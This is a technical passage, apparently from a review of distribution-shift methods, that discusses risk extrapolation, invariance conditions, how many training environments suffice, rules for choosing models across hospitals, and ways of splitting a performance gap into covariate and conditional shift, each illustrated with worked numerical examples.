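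A higher threshold gives a flatter function and a tighter bound, but a model trained to use only very informative features may rely on patterns specific to the seen environments, which raises V.

The larger practical difficulty is that computing the expansion function requires data from the unseen environments. Ye and colleagues could plot theirs because they had the held-out images and their labels. A hospital with labelled data from the new site could measure the model's error there directly, without the function. Ye and colleagues' rule for choosing between models therefore uses variation in the seen environments and replaces the unknown function with a single weight.

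### Risk extrapolation

Another approach looks at the risks themselves. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that new environments will differ from the seen ones in the same ways that the seen ones differ from one another, but perhaps by more. Their main method, V-REx, trains a model to minimise

sum of the risks + β × variance of the risks

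over the training environments. With β = 0, this is ordinary training on environments of equal size. As β grows, the method comes to insist on equal risks.

The reasoning behind the penalty is clearest in a related method, minimax risk extrapolation. It minimises the largest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. If no weight may fall below λ, and there are m environments, this largest sum is:

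(1 − mλ) × largest risk + λ × sum of the risks

With λ = 0, it is the worst training risk. Negative values of λ extrapolate beyond it.

Krueger and colleagues tested both methods on a version of the Colored MNIST digit task. Green digits belong to the 5–9 group 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. If red digits follow the opposite pattern, a model that uses only colour is wrong 20% and 10% of the time in the training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. A model that uses only shape is wrong 25% of the time in all three, because of random label noise.

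The colour model's worst training error is 20%, lower than the shape model's 25%. With λ = −1, however, the extrapolated error is 3 × 20 − 30 = 30% for the colour model and 3 × 25 − 50 = 25% for the shape model, so the shape model is preferable. The test environment is itself an extrapolation of this kind, with a weight of 8 on the 80% environment and −7 on the 90% environment, so the colour model's test error is 8 × 20 − 7 × 10 = 90%. V-REx also selects the shape model if β exceeds 80, when the risks are these error rates written as fractions.

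| Accuracy on Colored MNIST | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimising the worst training risk | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Network without access to colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This experiment suits the method well, because the colour relationship already varies in training and the test shifts it further in the same direction. On each of four data sets from DomainBed, a standard benchmark, V-REx scored within one percentage point of ordinary training. It also could not help with Ye and colleagues' swapped backgrounds, because the colour model makes no errors in any seen environment there, so its risks are equal and the penalty is zero.

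### When equal risks identify a stable mechanism

Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal risks across environments can show how the outcome is produced. They assume that the inputs include all direct causes of the outcome, that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the noise in the outcome is the same for all values of the inputs. In a linear system whose environments include three different interventions on each input, a linear model has equal squared error in every environment only if its coefficients are the true causal ones.

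An example with one input shows why three environments are necessary. Let Y = X + noise, and suppose researchers set X to 1 in one environment and to −1 in another. A model that always predicts 0 has a risk of 1 plus the noise variance in both, so requiring equal risks does not rule it out. If they set X to 2 in a third environment, that model's risk rises to 4 plus the noise variance, while the true model's risk stays at the noise variance. In general, a wrong model's risk is a quadratic function of the value at which researchers fix X, so it can be the same for at most two values of X.

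Real environments rarely meet these conditions. With 20 inputs, the theorem requires 60 interventions, each fixing one input at a chosen value. Two hospitals usually differ in many inputs at once, and often in noise as well.

### Equal risks with useless predictions

Differences in noise are enough to make the method fail. Let Y = X + noise at two hospitals, and let X and the noise have mean 0 and be independent. At the first hospital, X has variance 2.8 and the noise has variance 0.1. At the second, X has variance 1 and the noise has variance 1.9. A line through the origin with slope b has these risks:

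First hospital: 2.8(1 − b)² + 0.1

Second hospital: (1 − b)² + 1.9

The risks at the two hospitals are equal only if (1 − b)² = 1, so b must be 0 or 2. The true slope, b = 1, gives unequal risks of 0.1 and 1.9. Always predicting 0 (b = 0) gives a risk of 2.9 at both hospitals, so it is perfectly stable but worse than the true slope at each one.

V-REx keeps the true slope up to β = 2.3, then moves towards the useless model as β increases further. At β = 10, the best slope is about 0.13 or, equally, 1.87.

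| | Risks | Performance spread | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | 0.1 and 1.9 | 1.8 | 0 and 0 |
| V-REx with β = 10 | 2.24 and 2.67 | 0.42 | 2.14 and 0.77 |
| Always predicting 0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 0 | 2.8 and 1.0 |

The equality is also a coincidence of these two hospitals. At a third hospital, where X has variance 5 and the noise has variance 1.9, always predicting 0 has a risk of 6.9, while the true slope still has a risk of 1.9. So zero spread across the seen environments guarantees neither good predictions nor zero spread elsewhere.

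Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that their method does not distinguish underfitting from inherent noise and so "can force the model to make equally bad predictions everywhere". In their simulations, it did poorly when the noise differed between environments, while invariant risk minimisation succeeded. Invariant risk minimisation would accept the true slope in this example, because the same line is best at both hospitals. Minimising the largest regret would select it too. The informativeness requirement in Ye and colleagues' framework serves a similar purpose. A constant feature has zero variation but also zero informativeness, so any positive informativeness threshold excludes it.

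V-REx did better than invariant risk minimisation on versions of Colored MNIST where the mix of classes, digits or colours also differed between the training environments, so these results do not show that invariant risk minimisation is better in general. If a simple model performs poorly on inputs that are rare in training, its risk will be higher in environments where those inputs are common, and penalising that difference in risk can help.

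In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) say that the motivation for V-REx lacked theoretical support, and they propose a slightly different penalty that finds an invariant predictor under certain conditions. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024), how well the extrapolation works depends on how diverse the training environments are.

### Whether the environments differ enough

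*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a more precise theory of this dependence on diversity for methods that look for a set of directions in the data whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment. Such a method can identify the right set only if no other set of the same size also meets that condition. If a misleading feature behaves identically in every training environment, as with the swapped backgrounds, the method is no longer guaranteed to find the right set.

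Adding one environment can settle which inputs have a stable relationship with the outcome. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives simulated examples with two inputs. With two environments, the data support two answers, either that only one input has such a relationship or that both together do. A third environment rules out one answer, though it presumably would not have done so if it had resembled the first two.

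*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that several sets of inputs can pass the stability test, even when the environments are diverse. It also proves that, under certain conditions on the environments, the outcome's direct causes are the only minimal passing set, meaning the only one that contains no smaller passing set. With a finite sample, the unstable sets must also fail the test by a clear margin, or estimation error could hide their instability.

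If the training environments are too alike, the data may not determine a model's robust risk, which is its worst risk under a specified set of shifts. The robust risk is partially identified when the training data are compatible with more than one value. For this setting, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, minimise the largest compatible value and prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal. On gene expression data, those methods fell further behind their approach as the share of test data from unseen environments grew.

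Diverse training environments also have to cover the right input values. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that the training environments together cover every value of the factors that cause the outcome, though not necessarily in the same proportions as in new environments. It cites an earlier proof that generalisation is impossible without this coverage, even in a simple linear setting.

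### How many environments are enough

Suppose the environments are independent draws from one source. The rank argument does not apply to a model trained on them, so a guarantee has to allow for the training. *TimeWarp* (2026), a study of AI agents that use websites, treats versions of a website as environments and derives a simple bound of this kind. With k environments, M observations in each, |Θ| candidate models and losses between 0 and B, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

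expected risk in a new environment ≤ average training loss + B√[L / (2kM)] + B√[L / (2k)]

where L = log(4|Θ|/δ). The middle term represents sampling error within environments, and the last represents differences between them.

With 1,000 candidate models, error rates as the loss and 95% confidence, L is 11.3. Five hospitals with 400 patients each give a middle term of 0.05 and a last term of 1.06, so the bound exceeds 1 and places no limit on an error rate. Testing 40,000 patients at each hospital would reduce the middle term to 0.005 but leave the last term unchanged. Reducing the last term to 0.1 would take about 565 hospitals. The bound allows for the worst case, so far fewer hospitals may be enough in practice.

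This bound concerns the average risk over new environments. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) seek a stronger guarantee, an error rate of at most τ in nearly every environment. They assume only that some model in the predictive family has an error rate below τ by a small margin α in every environment. Their method selects the model whose highest error rate across the seen environments is lowest. Ordinary training can fail at this task. If one model has an error rate of 30% everywhere, and another has 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the rest, ordinary training selects the second because its average is lower, at 25%.

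The number of environments this takes depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension, D. It is the size of the largest group of environments for which the family contains a model for every possible pattern of success and failure. A model succeeds in an environment if its error rate is below τ − α and fails if its error rate is above τ. If two hospitals form such a group, the family includes models that succeed at both, at neither, at only the first, and at only the second. A researcher with data from only the first hospital cannot tell whether a model that succeeds there would also succeed at the second.

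With n training environments, the share of environments where the selected model's error exceeds τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

constant × [D log²n + log(1/δ)] / n

Keeping failures to 5% therefore takes about 20D environments, ignoring the constant and the logarithms. Dwork and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly extended set of environments and a somewhat stricter error limit. For instance, if D is 8, no method that sees only five environments can guarantee a failure share below 10% in all such cases.

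The dimension is 1 when every model has nearly the same error rate in all environments. It is never more than a constant times log(1/α) times the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of the largest number of observations that models in the family can label in every possible way. If it is possible to learn a model from the family using a single environment, it is therefore also possible to learn one that generalises to new environments, given data from enough environments. But Dwork and colleagues say that D is generally difficult to compute, so a hospital network cannot readily use the formula to decide how many sites to recruit.

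In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) considers how many observations each environment should supply. The answer for E environments has the form a/E + b, so each can supply less data as E grows, but never less than b. The theorem behind this formula is stated for environments that may each have a different best classifier, but it is false in that generality. The proof gets an inequality backwards by assuming that one pooled model fits the training data at least as well as separate models do. Suppose the label is 1 for positive X in half of the environments and 1 for negative X in the others. Any single classifier's error rates in the two kinds of environment sum to 100%, so its average regret stays at 50%, while the theorem's bound goes to zero as the data grow. The formula may still be a useful guide when one model is close to the best in every environment.

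Zheng's bound for new environments has an additional term proportional to the average distance between the training and new distributions. More training data do not shrink this term, and Zheng says nothing can be done about it without access to the new environments. The distance is the sum of two distances, each as large as 0.83 at most. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound becomes uninformative once this sum averages more than about 0.35.

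## Choosing a model when the test environment is unknown

Without data from the new environment, an analyst has to choose between models by their results in the environments already seen. Several reasonable rules for doing this can select different models from the same results because they are based on different attitudes to risk.

### Four rules and five hospitals

In the five-hospital example, model A has error rates of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 22%, and model B has 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14%. The table gives each model's score under each rule, in percent, where lower is better:

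| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.0 | 12.8 | A |
| Worst case | 22 | 14 | B |
| 0.8-quantile | 11 | 13 | A |
| 0.9-quantile | 22 | 14 | B |
| Mean + 0.1 × standard deviation | 12.6 | 12.9 | A |
| Mean + 0.5 × standard deviation | 14.9 | 13.2 | B |

Choosing the model with the lowest mean error suits a buyer who will use it at many similar hospitals and wants the fewest errors in total, so four good results can make up for a bad one. Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case error suits a regulator who has to answer for every hospital, but this uses only one result per model. Choosing by a quantile of the errors is a compromise between the two.

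The last rule puts a price on spread. With a weight λ of 0.5, an analyst accepts a mean half a point higher in return for a standard deviation one point lower. The two models tie when

12.0 + 5.70λ = 12.8 + 0.84λ

which gives λ = 0.8/4.86, or about 0.16. Below this value the rule selects A, and above it B.

A weight of 0.16 on the standard deviation is small. If error rates followed a normal distribution, the mean plus 0.16 standard deviations would be roughly the 57th percentile, so an analyst who cared about results even slightly worse than the median would choose B. But A has the lower observed error rate at quantiles up to 0.8. The two comparisons disagree because A's error rates are far from normally distributed.

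A's 0.8-point lead on the mean is also weak evidence. With 400 patients per hospital, sampling noise alone gives that lead a standard error of about 1 point if the two models' errors are independent.

Penalizing the standard deviation can also count against a model for doing much better at one hospital. Suppose a third model has error rates of 12, 12, 13, 13 and 4%. It matches B at four hospitals and is 10 points better at the fifth. Its mean is 10.8 and its standard deviation is 3.8, so the rule prefers B for any λ above about 0.67. The rule can even prefer a model that is worse at every hospital, which the mean, the worst case and the quantiles never do.

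### Validation when the same environments supply the training data

The comparison so far assumes that both models were trained on other data. But usually the same few environments have to be used for both training and selection. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways of handling this. It also released DomainBed, the benchmark on which Krueger and colleagues' V-REx did about as well as ordinary training.

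The choice concerns hyperparameters, which are settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. The three procedures are:

- Validation on training environments. The researcher sets aside part of the data from each training environment, pools these parts, and selects the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the new environment resembles the training ones.
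- Leave-one-environment-out validation. For each setting of the hyperparameters, the researcher trains one model per training environment, leaving that environment out and testing on it. The setting with the highest average accuracy wins, and the researcher retrains with it on all the training environments. This assumes that old and new environments come from one source.
- Selection on test data. The researcher selects the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, because those labels would not be available in practice.

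Pooling and leave-one-out both favor the model with the lowest mean score, but pooling weights every observation equally, while leave-one-out weights every environment equally. An analyst could also compare models by the worst case or a quantile of their leave-one-out scores.

Model selection matters a great deal here because no validation set resembles the test data. Some earlier papers did not explain how their hyperparameters were chosen, so the choice may have relied on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. The results of V-REx, for example, depend so heavily on the penalty weight β that it cannot be evaluated as a single method without a rule for setting β.

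They tested nine algorithms on seven image data sets, with 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test environment. They repeated everything three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy in the held-out environments, in percent:

| Selection procedure | Ordinary training, all seven data sets | Ordinary training, without Colored MNIST | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST |
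|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 | 69.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test data | 68.9 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation beats ordinary training by almost 12 points when models are selected on test data, but does slightly worse when they are selected on validation data from the training environments. Two papers that used different selection procedures could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same algorithm.

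No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three procedures. Ordinary training also matched or beat the best published averages on four of the data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this partly to a larger network and careful tuning, and add that other methods might improve with the same changes.

Leave-one-out validation has the worst results, mostly because of Colored MNIST, which has only three environments. With one reserved for testing and another left out, each model trains on a single environment, where nothing indicates that colour is unreliable. On the other six data sets, the deficit is 0.8 points. The result is therefore stronger evidence against leaving out environments when there are very few than against the procedure in general.

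Selecting models on test data does not set an upper limit on accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluated each hyperparameter setting on the test environment only once, without early stopping. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four image styles, ordinary training reached 67.1% accuracy with this method and 67.5% with validation on the training environments.

### Subtracting feature variation

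Ye and colleagues, whose bounds tie the gap between seen and unseen risk to feature variation, propose a rule that uses variation as well as accuracy. It selects the model with the highest value of

validation accuracy − r₀ × average feature variation

The form resembles the mean plus λ standard deviations, but it penalizes differences in the features instead of differences in the error rate.

The weight r₀ stands in for the unknown expansion function. Ye and colleagues estimate it from the candidate models:

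r₀ = standard deviation of accuracy / standard deviation of variation

The comparison includes only candidates whose accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best, because a few models that failed badly would distort the ratio. In effect, an increase of one standard deviation in variation counts against a model as much as a drop of one standard deviation in accuracy.

Suppose one model has an accuracy of 90% and a variation of 0.30, and another has 88% and 0.22. If the standard deviations among the candidates are 2 percentage points for accuracy and 0.04 for variation, r₀ is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. The scores are 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 and 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77, so the second model scores higher. If the other candidates had been more alike in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, r₀ would be 0.2. The scores would then be 0.840 and 0.836, and the first model would score higher. The choice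 between two models therefore depends on which other models are candidates, and not on how different the new environment is likely to be, which the expansion function measures.

The rule also departs from the theorem behind it by averaging over single features, whereas the theorem's bound uses the most variable weighted combination of features. The average weights all features equally, including those the final layer barely uses. Ye and colleagues call the rule heuristic and say that the average was enough to improve selection in practice.

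#### Results on three image benchmarks

They compared the rule with validation accuracy alone on Office-Home, PACS and VLCS. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of objects, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. Each data set has four environments, and each environment served once as the unseen one, which gives 12 settings. For each setting, they trained 200 ResNet-50 models with five algorithms and various hyperparameters.

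| Accuracy in the unseen environment | Validation accuracy alone | With variation penalty | Change in each of the four settings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% | +3.52, +1.32, +0.66, +1.14 |
| Office-Home | 67.09% | 68.09% | +3.91, −0.49, +0.48, +0.06 |
| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% | +0.35, +2.15, 0, 0 |

The gains are small, with a median change of about 0.6 points. Accuracy rose in nine settings, stayed the same in two where both rules selected the same model, and fell in one where the unseen style was clip art. More than half of the total improvement comes from the two settings where art was the unseen style, one in PACS and one in Office-Home.

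Ye and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their table has no error bars. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported standard errors of 0.5 points on PACS and Office-Home and 0.3 on VLCS for ordinary training with validation on the training environments. If two selected models had independent errors of this size, the average gains would be 1.4 to 2.3 times the standard error of the difference between the models. The nine gains and one loss make chance alone a less plausible explanation, but the settings within a data set share most of their images, so their results are not independent.

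The rule has a much clearer advantage on Colored MNIST, where Ye and colleagues found that models with higher validation accuracy did worse in the unseen environment and models with lower variation did better. But they designed that experiment to illustrate how validation accuracy fails.

### Does higher accuracy carry over anyway?

The main argument against penalising variation is that models with higher accuracy in the training environments usually have higher accuracy in new ones too. Miller and colleagues reported this pattern in 2021, and it has become known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define it with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. For some slope a, every model satisfies approximately

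Φ⁻¹(accuracy in training environments) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new environments)

With a = 2, a model with 90% accuracy in the training environments has 74% in the new ones, and a model with 95% has 79%. Both lose about 16 points, so performance spread is large, but their order stays the same. If the line held exactly, choosing by validation accuracy would always give the best model, and adding a variation penalty could only make the choice worse.

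In practice the line is approximate, and a strong correlation over thousands of models, many of them poor, is weak evidence of how the best few rank. Salaudeen and colleagues found a strong positive correlation on PACS with sketches as the new environment. In the same setting, Ye and colleagues' rule still gained 1.1 points over choosing by validation accuracy. Both results can hold because the rule mainly has to choose between models whose accuracies are already close.

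#### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

Other researchers doubt that the line is as general as it looks. Teney and colleagues (2023) reported other patterns on some real data sets when they used a more diverse selection of models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks produce the line because their new environments lack the shifts that make misleading features harmful.

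*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an account of that work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If cows stand on grass in 90% of the training images and 80% of the test images, relying on the background raises accuracy on both. If they stand on grass in only 10% of the test images, relying on the background raises training accuracy but lowers test accuracy. A benchmark where the background helps in both training and testing cannot show whether a method prevents that loss.

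This is a good reason not to conclude from DomainBed that ordinary training is always enough, but it doesn't establish how often shifts of the second kind occur in real deployments. A hospital whose future patients resemble a benchmark's test data would still do well to select a model by validation accuracy.

#### Sub-populations where the order reverses

The aggregation paper looks for reversals inside the benchmarks' existing test data. Its method, OODSelect, starts from a table of which models, out of several hundred or several thousand, classified each test case correctly. It then uses gradient descent to search for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy correlates most negatively with their accuracy in the training environments. Salaudeen and colleagues use separate groups of models for the search and for the final measurement, so the reversal has to hold for models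 not used to find it.

The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Data set | Models | Share of the test data in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, finding or no finding | 1,800 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 710 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 41% |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 25% |
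| PACS | 2,804 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset. Models that were better overall tended to do worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest.

The search uses the test labels to look for reversals, so it is unsurprising that it finds some, and their size matters more than their existence. Wrong labels could also produce a reversal, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. If they did, the cases that models misclassify most often should also show a strong reversal, but Salaudeen and colleagues found only a weak correlation in those cases. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. In the published abstract, they write that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different cases, but in an earlier version they wrote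 that it often is.

The reversal matters when choosing a model only if the new environment contains many cases like those in the subset. A hospital with the same mix of patients as the full X-ray test set should still prefer the models with higher validation accuracy, but a clinic that mostly treats pleural disease might not. The dispute is again partly about average versus worst-case performance. A reversal also shows only that validation accuracy can mislead, not that selecting for low feature variation would identify the right model.

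Unlabelled data from the new environment may not be enough to choose a model. Yu and colleagues found that methods that predict accuracy without labels failed on sub-populations defined by a strongly misleading attribute. When they divided PACS by object category instead, the five methods they tested had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

### When an unstable predictor helps

Dropping a feature can be a mistake even when its relationship with the outcome is known to vary. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study outcomes that have an unrecorded cause. For example, a laboratory measurement may reflect a patient's unrecorded underlying condition without itself causing the outcome. The measurement is then a useful proxy for the condition as long as the laboratory takes it in the same way.

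In their running example, the outcome Y depends on a recorded cause C and a hidden cause U, and X is the proxy:

Y = U + C + noise

X = U − C + noise

U, C and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the model uses only C, the best prediction of Y is C. Its mean squared error is 2, because U and the outcome noise each contribute 1. If the model also uses X, it can estimate U, because X + C equals U plus noise. The best estimate of U is half of X + C, so the best prediction of Y becomes 1.5C + 0.5X, and the error falls to 1.5.

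If researchers fit both models before any shift and then apply them to shifted data, the errors are:

| Shift | Without X | With X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of U rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in U | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in X | 2 | 2.5 |

The proxy helps under every shift except the last, where the measurement becomes less reliable. It helps most in the second and third rows, because it picks up part of the change in the hidden cause. A strict search for stable relationships would not find a safe model here, since the relationship between C and Y also changes when the mean of U moves. In Zuo and Wang's simulations, which fit the models to 20 training environments for each type of shift, the proxy likewise lowers the error until the disturbance to X becomes strong.

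The method chooses a set of inputs for each new environment. It first fits one model for each possible set to all the training data. It then learns a rule from the training environments that links summaries of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations, to the set that predicts best. In a new environment, the analyst computes the same summaries from unlabelled data and applies the rule. For instance, extra noise in X raises its variance and weakens its correlation with C, whereas a change in the mean of U leaves both unchanged.

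The method can learn the rule only if the proxy fails in some of the training environments. The shifts must also be distinguishable from the inputs. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary is enough when a shift in the hidden cause and a shift in the proxy look the same in the inputs but require the model to use different ones. The last two rows of the table show such a pair. The variance of X rises from 3 to 7 in both, and its covariance with C stays at −1, but the model should keep X under one shift and drop it under the other.

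In simulations and two applications, the method predicted better than models that used a fixed set of inputs, including models restricted to causes or to stable relationships, although the gains were small for census incomes. The method adapts only its choice of inputs. Zuo and Wang find this preferable to letting every coefficient change with the environment when many inputs need no adaptation, or when the shifts in the training data do not cover those in the test data.

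### The winner's score

Whatever the rule, the selected model tends to score better on the environments used to select it than on new ones. An analyst who chooses model B for its worst case of 14% might report 14% as the worst to expect. Applying the rule to four hospitals and testing the selected model on the fifth is a fairer check.

Without hospital 5, A's worst error rate is 11% and B's is 13%, so the worst-case rule selects A, which then has an error rate of 22% at hospital 5. When any other hospital is left out, hospital 5 is in the data and the rule selects B. The error rates at the five left-out hospitals are 12, 12, 13, 13 and 22%, with a mean of 14.4%. This mean is higher than that of always using A or always using B, and the rule does not prevent the 22% error rate when hospital 5 is missing from the data.

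Random variation in which patients are sampled adds to the bias. If 20 models all have a true error rate of 12% and make independent errors on 2,000 patients each, the lowest observed rate will average about 10.6%.

Validation scores are a much less reliable guide for choosing a model when some groups are small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for correcting models that rely on misleading features. It selected models by average group accuracy, which weights every group equally, but in all but one of the data sets each minority group had only two cases. The corrected models scored well above their test scores in validation, which sometimes led to the wrong choice of hyperparameters. A model that is right for only 20% of a minority group has a 4% chance of classifying both cases correctly. Among 20 such models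 with independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is 56%.

#### Correcting for selection

The simplest correction is to split the data, selecting on one part and scoring on the other. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, compare this with a method that uses all the data for both steps and widens the error margin to compensate. Both methods put a band around the whole distribution of a model's loss, so the analyst can read off any quantile. Both also guarantee that, on average, the band fails to contain the entire true distribution for at most a share δ of the selected models.

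With splitting, the band extends this far on either side of the observed distribution, where m is the number of observations kept for scoring:

√[log(2/δ) / (2m)]

The second method replaces m with the full number of observations, n, and δ with a much smaller number. That number comes from e-values, which measure statistical evidence and remain valid when the analyst decides what to test after seeing the data. It shrinks as the selected models become a smaller share of the candidates, because a model picked from many is more likely to have done well by chance.

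Suppose an analyst selects one of 20 models using data from 2,000 patients, with δ = 0.1. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, the band gives a margin for the error rate. Ignoring the selection would give a margin of 2.7 percentage points, which is too narrow. Keeping half of the patients for scoring gives 3.9 points, and reusing all of them for both selection and scoring gives 4.8. Reuse lets the analyst select on the full data, but it gives a narrower band only when a split would leave less than about a third of the data for scoring.

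Reusing the data does better when the analyst keeps many of the candidates. When Farzaneh and Simeone selected 30 of 43 configurations of a language model that writes database queries, reuse gave better guaranteed performance than splits that left 20 to 40% of the data for scoring. They also report that reuse gave a markedly narrower band than an even split in a simulation that selected 1,000 of 2,000 models with 20 observations. By their formulas, however, the even split's band should be slightly narrower, at 0.39 compared with 0.40.

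The guarantee assumes that each model's observations are independent draws from one distribution. If the observations are patients from five known hospitals, the guarantee accounts for chance variation among those patients but doesn't cover a sixth hospital that differs from the five. To cover new hospitals, the analyst has to treat each hospital's error rate as one observation and assume that the hospitals are independent draws from one distribution. With five hospitals and a choice between models A and B, the margin for the share of hospitals below any given error rate is 80 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 320 hospitals.

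## Finding out why performance varies

A model's error rate may be higher in a new environment for several reasons. The environment may have more of the kinds of cases the model already predicted poorly, or the outcome may depend on the inputs in a different way. The outcome may also vary more among people with the same inputs, or depend on a variable nobody recorded. Each cause calls for a different response, so a hospital that sees a low score for one of Epic's tools cannot tell from the score alone whether to reweight its data, refit the model or record another variable.

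### Splitting a gap in two

Suppose a model has these error rates at the hospital where researchers built it (the source) and at a new one (the target):

| | Source: share of patients | Source: error rate | Target: share of patients | Target: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Old | 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 100% | 20% |

To explain the 12-point gap, an analyst can imagine a hospital with the target's mix of patients and the source's error rates. Its overall error rate would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14%. The change in mix therefore accounts for 6 points (from 8 to 14%), and the higher error rate among old patients accounts for the other 6 (from 14 to 20%).

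But the analyst could equally imagine a hospital with the source's mix and the target's error rates. Its error rate would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10%. Now the higher error rate among old patients explains only 2 points, and the change in mix explains 10.

Both calculations are correct. Changing only the mix adds 6 points, and changing only the error rate adds 2. The remaining 4 points arise because the target has more old patients and the model also has a higher error rate on them there. These points go to whichever cause is changed second. Averaging the two orders gives 8 points for the mix and 4 for the error rate, but averaging is a convention.

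The split is also less certain than the gap. With 400 patients at each hospital, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the source has only 80 old patients, so the 10-point rise in that group has a standard error of about 5.4 points and could be noise.

### Comparing patients that both hospitals have

Cai and colleagues use a third mix of patients, between the source's and the target's. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x at the source and the target, the density of the shared mix is proportional to

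p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

This is high only for inputs that are common in both places. In the example, the shared mix is 64% young and 36% old, and the gap splits into three parts:

| Part of the gap | Change in error rate | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases: from the source's mix to the shared mix, with the source's error rates | 8.0% to 10.4% | 2.4 |
| Conditional shift: from the source's error rates to the target's, with the shared mix | 10.4% to 14.0% | 3.6 |
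| Unfamiliar cases: from the shared mix to the target's mix, with the target's error rates | 14.0% to 20.0% | 6.0 |

Covariate shift therefore accounts for 8.4 points and conditional shift for 3.6. These figures depend on how the analyst defines the shared mix. Defining it as the smaller of the two densities at each input would give 8.7 and 3.3. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice in practice.

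The comparison needs shared inputs because the source's error rate for a type of patient can be measured only if the source has such patients. If the source had treated no old patients, nobody could tell whether the model does worse on old patients at the target than it would have at the source. The shared mix would then contain only young patients, and the whole gap (now 15 points) would be attributed to unfamiliar cases. So when the third part is large, some of it may come from a changed relationship that can't be detected from the data.

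The analyst can train a classifier to predict a patient's hospital from the inputs, which avoids estimating the densities directly. With equally many patients from each hospital, the classifier would give an old patient a 75% chance of coming from the target and a young patient a 33% chance. Weighting each source patient by their chance of coming from the target turns the source's mix into the shared one, and weighting each target patient by their chance of coming from the source does the same for the target. These weights never exceed 1, so a few rare patients cannot dominate the estimate. The method requires enough outcomes from the target to evaluate a model, but not enough to train one.

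Cai and colleagues tested the method on their task of predicting employment from census data, by creating shifts whose causes they knew:

| Change to the training data | Main diagnosis | Remedy | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out education | Conditional shift | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Included only people up to age 25 | Unfamiliar cases | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
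| Included too many people up to age 25 | Covariate shift, with more weight on familiar cases | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

In the second test, the classifier also showed what was unfamiliar, because it relied most on age. In the first test, the diagnosis showed that something other than the mix had changed, but did not identify education as the missing variable. An analyst would have to work that out from what they know about the two states.

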